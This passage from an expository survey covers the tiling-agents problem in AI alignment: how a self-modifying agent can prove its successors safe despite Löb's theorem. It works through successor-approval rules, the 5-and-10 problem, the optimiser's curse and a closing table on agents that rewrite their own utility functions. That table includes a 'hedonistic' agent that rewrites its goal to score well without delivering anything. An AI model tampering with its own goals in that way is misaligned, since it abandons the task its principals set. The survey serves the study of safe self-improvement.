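A commenter on the write-up thinks the agent is right not to imitate. If an all-knowing predictor told the agent that it was about to take some action, the agent could infer that the action must be provably safe and take it for that reason, whichever action the predictor had named. The write-up was then amended to require the copy to have reached its answer by its own reasoning, which excludes this case. A trustworthy design would have to distinguish such a copy from the predictor.

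### Weaver's assertible statements

An agent may also need to trust proofs that already exist. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that runs short of memory, proves an important statement and writes it in a notebook. A week later, it reads the entry and correctly concludes that it proved the statement. But by Löb's theorem, it can't in general conclude from this that the statement is true, so it has to find the proof again.

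Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine with the same problem. The machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system that the machine uses. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine can't act on the report until it has checked every line of the proof, even though it knows the result in advance.

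Letting the machine act on "A is provable" wherever it may act on A helps with the notebook and the assistant, but not with every case. The machine might prove that, for each day, it can prove that no parcel is lost on that day, yet be unable to prove that no parcel is ever lost. Weaver therefore adds the term "assertible" to the theory, for statements that someone has a perfect rational warrant to assert. The machine may infer "A is assertible" from A, but Weaver's axioms do not include the reverse inference.

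With these axioms, the theory proves that everything it proves is assertible. This is weaker than proving that everything it proves is true, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. Weaver then adds a rule outside the theory that if a statement would license an action, so does the claim that the statement is assertible. The machine can now act on its assistant's report without checking the proof. Weaver also proves that if the original theory contains only true statements of arithmetic, the extended theory will never prove a false one or prove that a false one is assertible.

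Approving a successor is harder, because the agent must vouch in advance for everything the successor might do. Weaver's solution uses degrees of assertibility. A goal is assertible to degree 2 if it is assertible that the goal is assertible, and so on. The original agent may act if it can prove that the action makes its goal assertible to degree κ₁. Its successor needs degree κ₂, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and each later agent needs one degree less than the agent before it. The original agent reasons that whatever its successor does, there will be a proof that the action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₂. Everything provable is assertible, so the goal is assertible to degree κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, and the original agent may hand over to its successor.

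If the line never ends, the degrees κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … cannot all be ordinary whole numbers, because those cannot decrease forever. The theory does not specify their values. It is consistent because any finite stretch of the line could have ordinary values if the first were large enough. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

Under this argument, the original agent must prove that its successor will take some action, but that action could be handing over to a third agent. The argument alone therefore does not rule out a sequence of agents in which each hands over to the next and none does the task.

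Weaver also suggests a simpler arrangement in which the second agent may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean being allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its code. As with the tiling paper's suggester and verifier, the delivery agent could then install a far better planner, but it could not improve the part that decides when to act.

### Logics that avoid Löb's theorem

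Another way round the obstacle is to change the logic so that no one can derive Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four assumptions that together produce the theorem for an agent's knowledge or belief:

- The agent can form sentences that refer to themselves.
- It accepts what follows from what it accepts.
- It accepts everything the logic proves.
- If it accepts something, it accepts that it accepts it.

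The most widely used logics of knowledge and belief include the last of these, positive introspection, either as an axiom or as a consequence of other axioms. Ahrenbach argues that these logics become contradictory once agents can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics without positive introspection. In the first, an agent never believes something while also believing that it doesn't know it. In the second, which is weaker, an agent never believes something while knowing that it doesn't know it. Both logics keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, so an agent can know in general that its knowledge is reliable.

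An agent that relies on proofs cannot simply drop positive introspection. If T proves a statement, then T also proves that the statement is provable, because checking a proof is a calculation. The derivation of Löb's theorem uses this fact in its first step. An agent that used Ahrenbach's logics would have to base its knowledge on something other than proof in a theory like T. Ahrenbach does not apply the logics to building successors.

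An older paradox does not need positive introspection. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know the sentence, which proves it. But in Ahrenbach's logics an agent knows everything provable in the logic, so the agent does know the sentence. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a version of this contradiction, known as the paradox of the knower, in 1960. Ahrenbach's logics are consistent as written because they contain no such sentence, but the case for adopting them was that realistic agents can form such sentences. Their rules for belief avoid the paradox only because they do not include the principle that what an agent believes is true, and an agent that has to rely on its successor's conclusions being true needs some principle of that sort.

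## Comparing approval rules in a small formal game

Löb's theorem can defeat an approval rule that looks reasonable, so it helps to have a case small enough to check completely. Vladimir Slepnev gave one in 2017 in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program X is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate, as does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser.

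Saying yes to chocolate represents whatever the original wants all its successors to keep doing. Slepnev sets aside computing time by giving the programs a provability oracle, an imaginary device that immediately reports whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a given statement.

The game simplifies an earlier one from Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). The open problem, posed by Yudkowsky, is how, given Löb's theorem, an AI can replace itself with a better expected-utility maximiser that believes as much mathematics as the original does. In Fallenstein's game, an opponent shows the player one program after another. The player can stop and keep its score, or double the score and let the program it has just seen make the next decision. A bad program will self-destruct and lose everything. The game tests whether a rewrite keeps the original's goal. Fallenstein deliberately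 left out how to compare expected utility before and after the rewrite, and Slepnev's game leaves this out too.

### Rules that are too narrow or too generous

The simplest winning program accepts chocolate and refuses every successor, so it is safe but can never change. Another winner accepts only programs with exactly its own source code, so it refuses even harmless rewrites. In the discussion of Fallenstein's game, Yudkowsky also objects to designs that rely on recognising their own code. The ones he and Herreshoff tried had to treat "modify self" differently from every other action. Such an agent could not extend the same trust to a copy of itself that it had built out of transistors.

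A more flexible program accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA proves only truths, this program is a winner too, but the Löbian obstacle makes it refuse itself. To prove that the program is a winner, PA would have to prove that it never proves a chocolate-refusing program to be a winner. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would also be proving its own consistency.

Slepnev's next idea comes from game theory. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where programs can read each other's code, two programs can each cooperate on finding a proof that the other will cooperate, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the proofs exist. Applied directly to successors, this suggests that X should accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, because "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivial. Unfortunately, it also accepts everything else:

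1. Suppose PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". By its own rule, X accepts Y.
2. A winner accepts only winners. So if X is a winner, Y is a winner.
3. PA can follow steps 1 and 2, so it proves that if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the statement, whatever program Y is.

X therefore accepts programs that refuse chocolate, which makes it a loser.

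### Counting the steps to a loss

Slepnev's solution is to count the steps before a loss could occur. A program is safe for one step if it accepts chocolate. It is safe for n + 1 steps if it accepts chocolate and every program it accepts is safe for n steps. A winner is safe for every number of steps.

Under Slepnev's rule, which we can call the step rule, X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves this statement:

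For every n, if X is safe for n steps, then Y is safe for n steps.

In other words, Y provably cannot lose in fewer steps than X. A reader first took "steps" to mean computing steps, which would let a program pass by running X to the end before refusing chocolate. Slepnev replied that a step is a handover, so refusing chocolate is a loss in one step, however long the program takes.

The proof that X is a winner goes by induction:

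1. X says yes to chocolate, so it is safe for one step.
2. Suppose X is safe for n steps, and let Y be any program it accepts. PA proves that if X is safe for n steps, so is Y. If what PA proves is true, Y is safe for n steps.
3. So every program X accepts is safe for n steps, and X is safe for n + 1 steps.
4. X is therefore safe for every number of steps.

This proof assumes that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Consistency is not enough. If PA were consistent but proved the false statement that it is inconsistent, X could accept a program that says no to chocolate. An example is a program that refuses all successors and says yes to chocolate only if the oracle finds a contradiction in PA. PA would prove that this program says yes, so X would accept it, but the program would say no because the oracle would find no contradiction.

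The induction also takes place outside PA. Someone who trusts PA can use the induction to conclude that X is a winner, but PA cannot prove this without proving its own consistency. X accepts itself without such a proof, because it is trivially as safe as itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

The argument that defeated the previous rule fails here because, if X accepts Y and X is safe for n steps, it follows only that Y is safe for n − 1 steps, and the rule requires n. PA therefore cannot show in general that the statement is true if provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Model polymorphism similarly loses one day at each handover. Fallenstein's solution to the 2012 game was an early version of model polymorphism, in which a program accepts a successor if it can prove the successor safe for K steps, with K left unspecified. Fallenstein later reported a problem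 with the proof and posted a new attempt. Slepnev was not sure how the step rule related to this work.

Löb's theorem helps the step rule in one case. Let X′ be a rewritten version of X that applies the same rule, but with its own code in place of X's. If PA proves that X and X′ are safe for the same numbers of steps, then they accept the same programs, and so are in fact safe for the same numbers of steps. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that X and X′ are safe for the same numbers of steps. Each therefore accepts the other, although their code differs.

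### Wei Dai's subset rule

Wei Dai proposed another rule to Slepnev by email. X says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. This is a formal version of the subset rule, applied to the choice of successors. X accepts itself, since it accepts only programs that it accepts.

Its safety proof is shorter. Suppose X accepts Y, Y accepts Z, and Z accepts another program. If PA is sound, X accepts everything Y accepts, including Z. X therefore also accepts everything Z accepts, and so on. So X would directly accept every program in the line, and X accepts only programs that accept chocolate.

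By the same argument, X refuses any Y that would accept even one program X refuses. For such a Y, the statement "Y accepts only programs that X accepts" is false, so a sound theory cannot prove it. X refuses Y even if accepting the extra program would be justified. The set of acceptable successors can therefore shrink from one program to the next but never grow.

Slepnev reported that he had found a program that the step rule accepts and Dai's rule does not, but left it as a puzzle for readers. A pair of small programs, P and Q, solves it:

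- P asks the oracle whether PA proves 0 = 1. If not, it says yes to chocolate, and otherwise it says no. It refuses every successor.
- Q always says yes to chocolate. It asks the oracle the same question. If PA does not prove 0 = 1, Q accepts P and nothing else. Otherwise it accepts nothing.

PA can prove that Q is a winner. If PA proves 0 = 1, Q has no successors. Otherwise, Q's only possible successor is P, which outputs yes and has no successors. The step rule accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, so it accepts Q.

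Dai's rule refuses P because accepting P would require PA to prove that P accepts chocolate, and so to prove its own consistency. But PA is in fact consistent, so Q accepts P. Since Q accepts a program that Dai's rule refuses, Dai's rule must refuse Q.

The step rule would also reject P as a candidate. It accepts Q because Q hands over to P only after checking the fact that makes P safe. A successor under the step rule may therefore accept programs that the original would reject, provided PA can prove that the successor's way of choosing them is safe.

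| X accepts Y if ... | Accepts itself? | Accepts Q? | Accepts programs that always refuse chocolate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No | No |
| Y has the same source code | Yes | No | No |
| PA proves Y is a winner | No | Yes | No |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PA proves Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA proves Y says yes and accepts only what X accepts | Yes | No | No |

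Slepnev also asked whether his program, S, and Dai's program, D, accept each other. D refuses S because S accepts Q. Löb's theorem settles whether S accepts D. Let E be the statement "for every n, if S is safe for n steps, then D is safe for n steps".

1. Suppose PA proves E, and let Y be any program that D accepts.
2. PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that D accepts, so it proves that Y is safe for at least as many steps as D.
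3. Combining this with E, PA proves that Y is safe for at least as many steps as S. So S accepts Y.
4. S therefore accepts everything that D accepts. If a line of successors leads from D to a loss, an equally short line leads from S to a loss, so E is true.
5. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, so it proves that E is true if provable. By Löb's theorem, it proves E.

S therefore accepts D, and by step 4 it also accepts every program that D accepts. The step rule is strictly more permissive than Dai's, and both are safe under the same assumption.

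### Proving that proofs will exist

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, changes what the program that accepts only provable winners has to prove. Payor calls a program good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is itself provably good. The new program accepts Y if its theory, which we can again take to be PA, proves that Y is good.

This program easily proves itself good, because it accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good. It has to show in advance only that later proofs will exist, not that they will be correct. Someone who trusts PA can then take each successor in turn and conclude that, being provably good, it is good and so accepts chocolate. Payor notes that someone had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

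The definition of "good" refers to itself, and a commenter worried that it might have many solutions and that programs using different ones would not approve each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

Payor's rule is Dai's 2017 rule in another form. The new program accepts exactly the programs that are provably good, so "every successor Y accepts is provably good" means that the new program would accept every successor Y accepts. So it accepts Y only if it can prove that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs the new program would accept, which is Dai's condition. It has the same limit as Dai's program and also refuses Q.

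This affects another of Payor's claims, that the new program accepts everything the original one did. The original accepts Q, since PA proves that Q is a winner. In the proof sketch, Payor assumes that whenever a program accepts a successor, the theory can prove that the program accepts it. This is true of an ordinary program that accepts a successor after finding a proof, because the theory can repeat the calculation. But Q accepts P because the oracle reports that a proof does not exist, which PA cannot confirm.

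Payor also gives an example, R, that the new program refuses but perhaps should accept. R says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if there is a proof that a proof of Y's goodness exists. PA cannot generally infer "a proof exists" from "PA proves that a proof exists", so it cannot show that R's successors are provably good.

The step rule does accept R, at least in Slepnev's version of the game, where programs have the oracle. Suppose PA proved that some proof existed when it did not. S would then accept a program that refuses all successors and says yes to chocolate only if the oracle confirms that the proof exists. This program would say no, so S would lose in two steps. So if S is safe for at least two steps, PA never proves that a nonexistent proof exists, and R accepts only programs that D accepts. R is then safe for at least as many steps as D, which is safe for at least as many as S. This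 argument can be formalised in PA, so S accepts R.

### An agent that makes the same decision every time

Programs in the chocolate game only approve successors. Slepnev's *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* (2017) describes a game in which they also answer questions. In each of a fixed number of rounds, an agent must answer a mathematical question about what a certain program returns, and name a successor to play the next round. The agent has too little time to run the program, but more than enough to find a PA proof of the answer. The questions get harder, so the first agent cannot answer them all in advance. The final score is the number of correct answers.

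In each round, Slepnev's agent, A, first makes a short search for a program B that would provably earn the highest score if every copy of A handed its work to B. This search ignores the question and uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. A then runs B. B uses PA alone to find a proof of the answer, returns the answer and names A as its successor.

A can prove that this B will answer every question correctly. If PA proved a wrong answer, it would also prove the right one, because PA can reproduce the program's calculation step by step. PA would then be inconsistent, which A's extra axiom rules out. A doesn't need to trust everything its successor might derive from the extra axiom, because the successor uses the axiom's consequences only to repeat a search that A has already done. Every copy of A ignores its question while searching, so every copy chooses the same B.

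This seems to meet the usual requirements. The first agent cannot predict the later answers, so it respects the Vingean principle, and the design can repeat from round to round. A might instead choose a B that names itself as successor, since that would score just as well, but a suitable tie-breaking rule prevents this. Slepnev still thought the agent was cheating by copying itself in a roundabout way, though he could not say which new principle would exclude this.

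A similar difficulty had come up in the discussion of Fallenstein's game, where Yudkowsky objected, in line with the Vingean principle, to designs in which a parent works out its child's exact strategy in advance. A commenter replied with a version of the game in which later programs get more time and need it to decode the next program's source code. The first program cannot work out what its successors will do, but they can still accept one another by proving that they all follow the same procedure. Each successor handles harder inputs, but its way of deciding does not improve.

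A commenter on the cheating agent described its method more generally. An agent can use a strong assumption, such as the soundness of PA, for a small amount of very predictable reasoning, and use only PA for everything else. When it considers another agent of the same type, it repeats that agent's reasoning from the assumption and trusts the rest. This might let an agent improve its code and still trust its future self. But the successor would need the assumption to choose its own successor, and could use it only in ways the original could predict. It could find proofs that the original would never find, but could not choose successors in a new way. The commenter thought this might seriously limit repeated self-improvement.

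The calculations might also multiply out of control as every agent simulated every other. The commenter was cautiously optimistic about this, since an agent can simulate another that assumes PA is sound without making that assumption itself.

Slepnev later noticed that A would accept some changes to itself, such as removing an inefficiency that provably does not affect its choice of B. The same-choice rule already allows such changes. He concluded that the next version of the problem should involve real self-improvement instead of self-reproduction, but said he had no idea how to formalize that.

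That problem cannot arise in the chocolate game, because all winners count as equally good. A program that refuses every successor does as well as one that accepts a long line of better ones. To prefer one safe successor to another, an agent has to compare how much utility each will achieve. Fallenstein was not at all sure that the proof idea from the 2012 game would work for an expected-utility maximiser.

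## Moving from a fixed goal to expected utility

An agent can prove that an action is safe by examining that action alone, but it can prove that the action is the best available only by comparing it with every alternative, including ones it will never take or has not thought of.

The argument for trusting a successor also has to change. An agent can safely hand over to a successor if everything the successor does is safe. But building a successor may be a mistake even if everything it does is good, because another successor might do better.

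### Satisficing, meliorising and maximising

A satisficing agent accepts any option that reaches a fixed threshold. A meliorising agent has a fallback and gives it up only for something provably better. A maximising agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the delivery agent averages 7 parcels a day. It can carry on, or hand over to one of three successors, J, K and L, which average 6, 8 and 9.

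| Criterion | Successors the agent may accept | What it has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, with a threshold of 6 | J, K, L | The successor averages at least 6 |
| Meliorising, with carrying on as the fallback | K, L | The successor averages more than 7 |
| Maximising | L | No other option averages more than 9 |

Satisficing keeps the yes-or-no form of a safety rule by replacing the goal "no parcel is lost" with "expected utility is at least 6". The agent again needs a proof about only one option. But the rule lets the agent accept J, which is worse than the agent itself, and J might then accept another successor that averages 6. Successors will never fall below the threshold, but the rule doesn't require them to improve. A threshold of 9 would leave only L, but the agent would have to know in advance that 9 was achievable. With a threshold of 10, it would refuse every successor.

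A melioriser's standard for accepting an option depends on its fallback. If the fallback is to leave the vans parked and deliver nothing, J passes again. Even with the better fallback, the agent may settle for K because it found the proof about K first. A maximiser could not settle for K, but it must rule out every other option before it can accept L.

### Overturned conclusions and unfinished searches

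Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 tiling paper is mostly about goals that are either met or missed. Its abstract, reproduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes the paper's extension to probability and expected utility as "very crude". The paper raises two objections to extending the proof-based rule to expected utility.

New information can overturn a probabilistic conclusion but not a proof. A theory that proves an action is safe still proves it after someone adds more axioms. By contrast, suppose the delivery agent expects 8 parcels from the north road and 7 from the south. It then learns that heavy rain fell overnight, and that the north road is open after only half of such nights. It now expects only 5 parcels from the north road, so it should go south.

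The first calculation contained no mistakes, but it left out the rain. So an agent that checks a calculation must also check that the calculation uses all the relevant evidence, which is much harder than checking a proof line by line.

The same complaint applies to successors. In the proof-based argument, the original agent reasons that if its successor has proved an action safe, the action is safe. It cannot likewise conclude that an action is worth 8 parcels because its successor has calculated that value, since the successor may have missed something the original knows or made a poor estimate. The original needs some other link between its successor's estimates and its own expectations.

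The other complaint is that an agent with limited time and memory cannot maximise. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs that are 1,000 bits long, a number with more than 300 digits. No agent can examine them all one by one, and to avoid doing so, it would need a general argument that none of them beats the one it chose. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein observes that realistic agents usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best.

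Meliorising seems a sensible response to the second complaint because the agent needs to compare only two options, though even that comparison can go wrong.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, and its utility is the number of dollars it takes. Vladimir Slepnev had earlier described an agent that makes such choices by proof. For each action, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take this action, my utility is n". It then takes the action with the highest n.

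The difficulty is that in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whether or not Q is true. So if the agent takes the five, the statement "if I take the ten, my utility is 1" is true, because "I take the ten" is false.

A bad choice can therefore justify itself. Let φ be the statement "if I take the five, my utility is 5, and if I take the ten, my utility is 1". Löb's theorem shows how the agent might come to prove it:

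1. Suppose the agent's theory proves φ, and the agent finds this proof before any other proof about the ten.
2. The agent compares 5 with 1 and takes the five.
3. Its utility is then 5, so the first half of φ is true. It did not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
4. The theory can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if φ is provable, φ is true. By Löb's theorem, it proves φ.

The agent takes the five, even though its theory has proved nothing false. The outcome depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs, which this outline leaves out. If the agent first found the ordinary proof that taking the ten gives 10, it would take the ten. Slepnev constructed an agent that finds the misleading proof first and takes the bad action, even though its proof system is sound.

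Fallenstein points out that a satisficer avoids the problem. Suppose it will take a note only if it can prove the statement "if I take this note, I get a utility of at least 7". If it proved this about the five, it would take the five and get 5, so the statement would be false. It therefore cannot prove this if its theory is sound. The satisficer needs a proof only about the action it actually takes, and for that action the "if" part of the statement is true.

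A melioriser also has to prove something about its fallback, which it abandons if it finds something better. Suppose the fallback is to take the ten, but the agent proves that taking the five gives 5 and taking the ten gives 1. It then takes the five, and because it never takes the ten, the false comparison is never tested. The fallback was meant to guarantee at least 10, but the agent gets only 5.

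The same thing could happen at a handover. Suppose the delivery agent would deliver ten parcels a day if it carried on, and a candidate successor would deliver five. If the agent proves "if I carry on, I will deliver one parcel a day", it will hand over to the successor, even though the successor is worse. The statement is then true in the logical sense, because the agent does not carry on.

One of Slepnev's solutions is known as playing chicken. Before comparing actions, the agent checks whether its theory proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. A sound theory can then never prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would respond by taking it. This also rules out the misleading proof that taking the ten gives 1. The theory can already prove that taking the ten gives 10, so the two proofs together would prove that the agent does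 not take the ten, which is impossible. But this argument requires the agent to check for proofs of any length. An agent that can check only proofs up to some limit may still be misled by the results of a longer search.

### Replacing "if" with an intervention

Another answer is to compare actions using causal graphs instead of the logical "if". Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes meliorisers that do this. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables determine which others. The agent is a node that takes an observation O as input and outputs an action A.

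The notation do(A := a) means that someone sets the node A to the value a from outside, whatever the agent's program would have chosen, and the rest of the graph then runs as usual. After observing o, the agent may take action a only if it can prove this, where f(o) is what its fallback policy would do:

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

Soares does not discuss the 5-and-10 problem, but the formula avoids it. Setting the action to "take the ten" gives a utility of 10, even if the agent's program would never take the ten. The claim that taking the ten gives 1 is therefore false, so a sound theory cannot prove it.

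However, the agent must have the right graph. Suppose another program has read the agent's code and already acted on a prediction of its choice. If the graph treats this prediction as a fixed past event, do(A := a) changes the action but not the prediction. The comparison then gives the wrong answer if the prediction would have been different for an agent that chose a.

The causal graph lets a melioriser approve a successor that is also a melioriser. Soares shows that the original can do this if its theory T proves four things:

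1. The successor always takes either its own fallback or an action that its theory T′ proves to be at least as good as that fallback.
2. The successor's fallback has at least as much expected utility as the original's.
3. Whatever T′ proves about such comparisons is true.
4. The original's action will actually install the successor.

The first and third points imply that the successor's choice is at least as good as its fallback, whatever it observes. The successor is therefore at least as good as its fallback when averaged over everything it might observe. By the second point, it is then at least as good as the original's fallback, which is what the original had to prove. Both agents measure this by the same utility function.

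Suppose the original and its successor have the same fallback, the south road, which is worth 7 parcels. The successor will also receive a road report. If the north road is open, the successor will prove that going north delivers 10 parcels and will go north. Otherwise, it will go south. It will average 9.4 parcels, like the agent in the earlier example that knew the state of the road. The original can approve the successor without calculating this average, because it knows that the successor will never leave its fallback for something worse.

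But the original has proved only that this successor will average at least 7. Another successor with the same fallback might never find a useful proof, and would then average exactly 7. The original could approve that successor on the same grounds, and the rule would give it no reason to prefer the better one.

The rule can also lead the original to refuse a good successor if the installation might fail. Soares mentions cosmic rays and other agents trying to control the same machine as possible causes. The original then has to account for the risk of failure, but it still counts only the successor's fallback if the installation works. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the installation fails and no parcels arrive. The original can count on only 0.98 × 7 = 6.86 parcels, which is less than 7, so it refuses, even though the successor would have averaged 0.98 × 9.4, or about 9.2. To pass, the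 successor would need a fallback worth at least 7 ÷ 0.98, or about 7.14 parcels.

The Löbian obstacle remains when "if" is replaced with an intervention, because the third condition requires T to prove that T′ is reliable. The successor must therefore use a weaker theory or one of the constructions that restore trust for limited classes of statements. The proof is a translation of Fallenstein and Soares's proof for an agent that has a default policy and an architecture very similar to the Gödel machine's. They intended their result for minor modifications, since they expected a self-modifying agent to leave most of its architecture intact most of the time.

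The fourth condition depends on the environment. Soares shows how to satisfy it in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build and reprogram other robots. The graph has a node for every square and every robot at each time step, plus nodes for each robot's observations and each tick of its processor. An agent that knows the rules well enough can prove that a program it writes into a nearby robot will run there. A delivery agent on real roads would rarely have such a complete description of its surroundings.

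### A series of maximisers

A melioriser can be sure only of its successor's fallback. To get the most from a successor, the original agent would want it to maximise, and would need reason to believe that this was the best design. Yudkowsky studied this case in a 2014 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers*. Its agents make choices in stages, and at each stage the agent replaces itself with a successor. "Subjective" means that each agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs.

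The aim was to find conditions under which such an agent would replace itself with another maximiser of the same type. Even an agent that wants as much utility as possible may not choose such a successor, because the successor can maximise only its own estimates of utility. If the original agent expects those estimates to be misleading, it may prefer a successor that does not always choose the option with the highest estimate.

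According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, the work began with one candidate condition and found that, because of the optimiser's curse, maximising at each stage was not optimal. The optimiser's curse is that an agent that picks the option with the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to overestimate that option. An option can come top because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so the winning estimate is more likely than most to be too high.

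### The optimiser's curse in numbers

Suppose one option is certainly worth 1. Every other option is worth 0, but the agent's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent takes its estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one.

The agent keeps the good option only if no rival's error exceeds 1. The chance that a single error is less than 1 is about 0.841. With two rivals, the agent therefore keeps the good option with probability 0.841², or about 71%. With n rivals, the probability is 0.841ⁿ.

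| Number of rivals | Chance of keeping the good option | Average estimate of the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| 100 | About 1 in 32 million | 2.51 | Almost 0 |

As the agent searches through more rivals to the good option, it expects more utility from its choice but gets less. This happens even though the good option is always available and the agent knows its exact value.

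The agent can get less than it expected even when no other option was better. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes a calculation by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who described the effect in a 2006 paper. Suppose three options are all worth 0 and the agent's estimates have the same errors as before. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the agent expects 0.85 more than it gets.

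If an earlier maximiser knew that its successor would face the 100 rivals in the table, it would not want the successor to maximise these estimates. A successor that ignored the estimates and always took the sure option would get 1 each time. The earlier maximiser would therefore choose a successor that did not maximise in the same way, and the design would not tile.

The curse also affects the choice of successor. If the delivery agent tests 100 candidates and adopts the one with the best score, that score probably exaggerates how good the candidate is. Testing more candidates raises the chance of finding a real improvement, but also of finding a candidate that scored well only by luck.

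### Why correct priors help

A defender of maximising can reply that the agent in this example treats a noisy estimate as an expected value, so it is not really maximising expected utility. A proper calculation starts from a prior, the probabilities the agent assigned before it saw the estimates. If the agent starts out certain that every rival is worth 0, no estimate will change its mind, and it will always keep the good option.

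Correct priors also help when some rivals are worth choosing. Suppose the rivals' true values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are as large as before. A rival's true value is then, on average, half its estimate, so the agent should halve every estimate and leave the sure option only for a rival with an estimate above 2. It will still sometimes be unlucky, but rivals with an estimate of 3 are worth 1.5 on average.

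With the correct prior, choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate adds no further bias. Each corrected estimate is already the average true value of that option, given everything the agent has seen. An option's rank follows from the estimates, so it gives the agent no new information, and the agent does not expect the option it chooses to turn out worse than estimated.

Judged by actual frequencies, an agent that uses subjective expected utilities can regularly get less than it expects. Suppose the agent in the last example believes that the standard deviation of the errors is 0.5, when it is really 1. It will multiply estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it will value a rival with an estimate of 1.5 at 1.2 and give up the sure option, although such rivals are worth only 0.75 on average. One could argue that a subjective expected utility has nothing to overestimate, because it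 summarises the agent's beliefs and does not measure anything outside them. That may be right if the agent's own beliefs are the standard.

A self-modifying agent may struggle to supply the right correction, because it needs accurate beliefs about the errors its successor will make, including errors from methods the agent cannot run itself. If the successor will search through more options, those beliefs must be accurate for unusually high estimates, because the successor will act on those.

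### What an earlier agent must believe about later estimates

A natural condition for trusting a later maximiser is that its estimates are right on average, though Yudkowsky's report may use a different one. Under this condition, if the earlier agent learned that the later agent values an option at 1.2, it would also expect the option to be worth 1.2. This is a strong requirement, but the optimiser's curse can return if it holds only for each option separately.

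Suppose the later agent can keep an option worth 1 or install one of two new planners. The planners have different interfaces but the same engine, so they have the same value, which is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent tests each planner once, and each test has an independent error with standard deviation 1. It overlooks the shared engine, so it estimates each planner's value as half of that planner's own test result, ignoring the other test.

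Each estimate is then right on average by itself. But suppose the first planner scores 2.4 and the second scores −0.6. The agent values them at 1.2 and −0.3, and installs the first. Both tests measured the same thing, so the best estimate uses both scores. It is their sum divided by 3, which is 0.6, so the agent should have kept the option worth 1. The first planner scored higher partly because its test was lucky, and the second planner's score was evidence of this.

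For a single choice, it is enough to meet a stronger condition, which is that the earlier agent would expect each option to be worth exactly what the later agent estimates, even after seeing all the later agent's estimates together. The earlier agent can then do no better with those estimates than to let the later agent choose the option with the highest one. In a long series of choices, the value of each option also depends on how well every subsequent agent will choose, so the earlier agent also needs justified expectations about those choices.

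Yudkowsky's report avoided the curse by constructing a function, η, that MIRI calls "extremely artificial" and says "should" allow expected-utility maximisers to tile. Such a construction can suggest that tiling is possible without giving any reason to think a realistic agent's beliefs would meet its requirements. The report left open which conditions are necessary and sufficient for tiling. Demski and colleagues later proved a tiling theorem, but *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* points out that it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

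## Showing that a maximiser has no reason to change itself

An agent has no reason to change itself if it expects no available change to do better than carrying on as it is. Several theorems prove that expected-utility maximisers meet this condition under various assumptions. Those assumptions also determine whether the available changes include a more capable successor.

### Foreseeing what a change will do

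*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* proves such a theorem for agents that are perfectly rational from the start. It compares three ways an agent might value a change to its policy or utility function. The three ways differ in which utility function the agent uses to judge later outcomes and which policy it expects to follow by then.

Suppose the delivery agent delivers 8 parcels a day. It finds that it can rewrite its utility function so that every day counts as 10, whatever happens to the parcels. After the rewrite it would have no reason to deliver any.

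| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge later days | Policy it expects to follow later | Value it gives the rewrite | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | 0 | Refuses |

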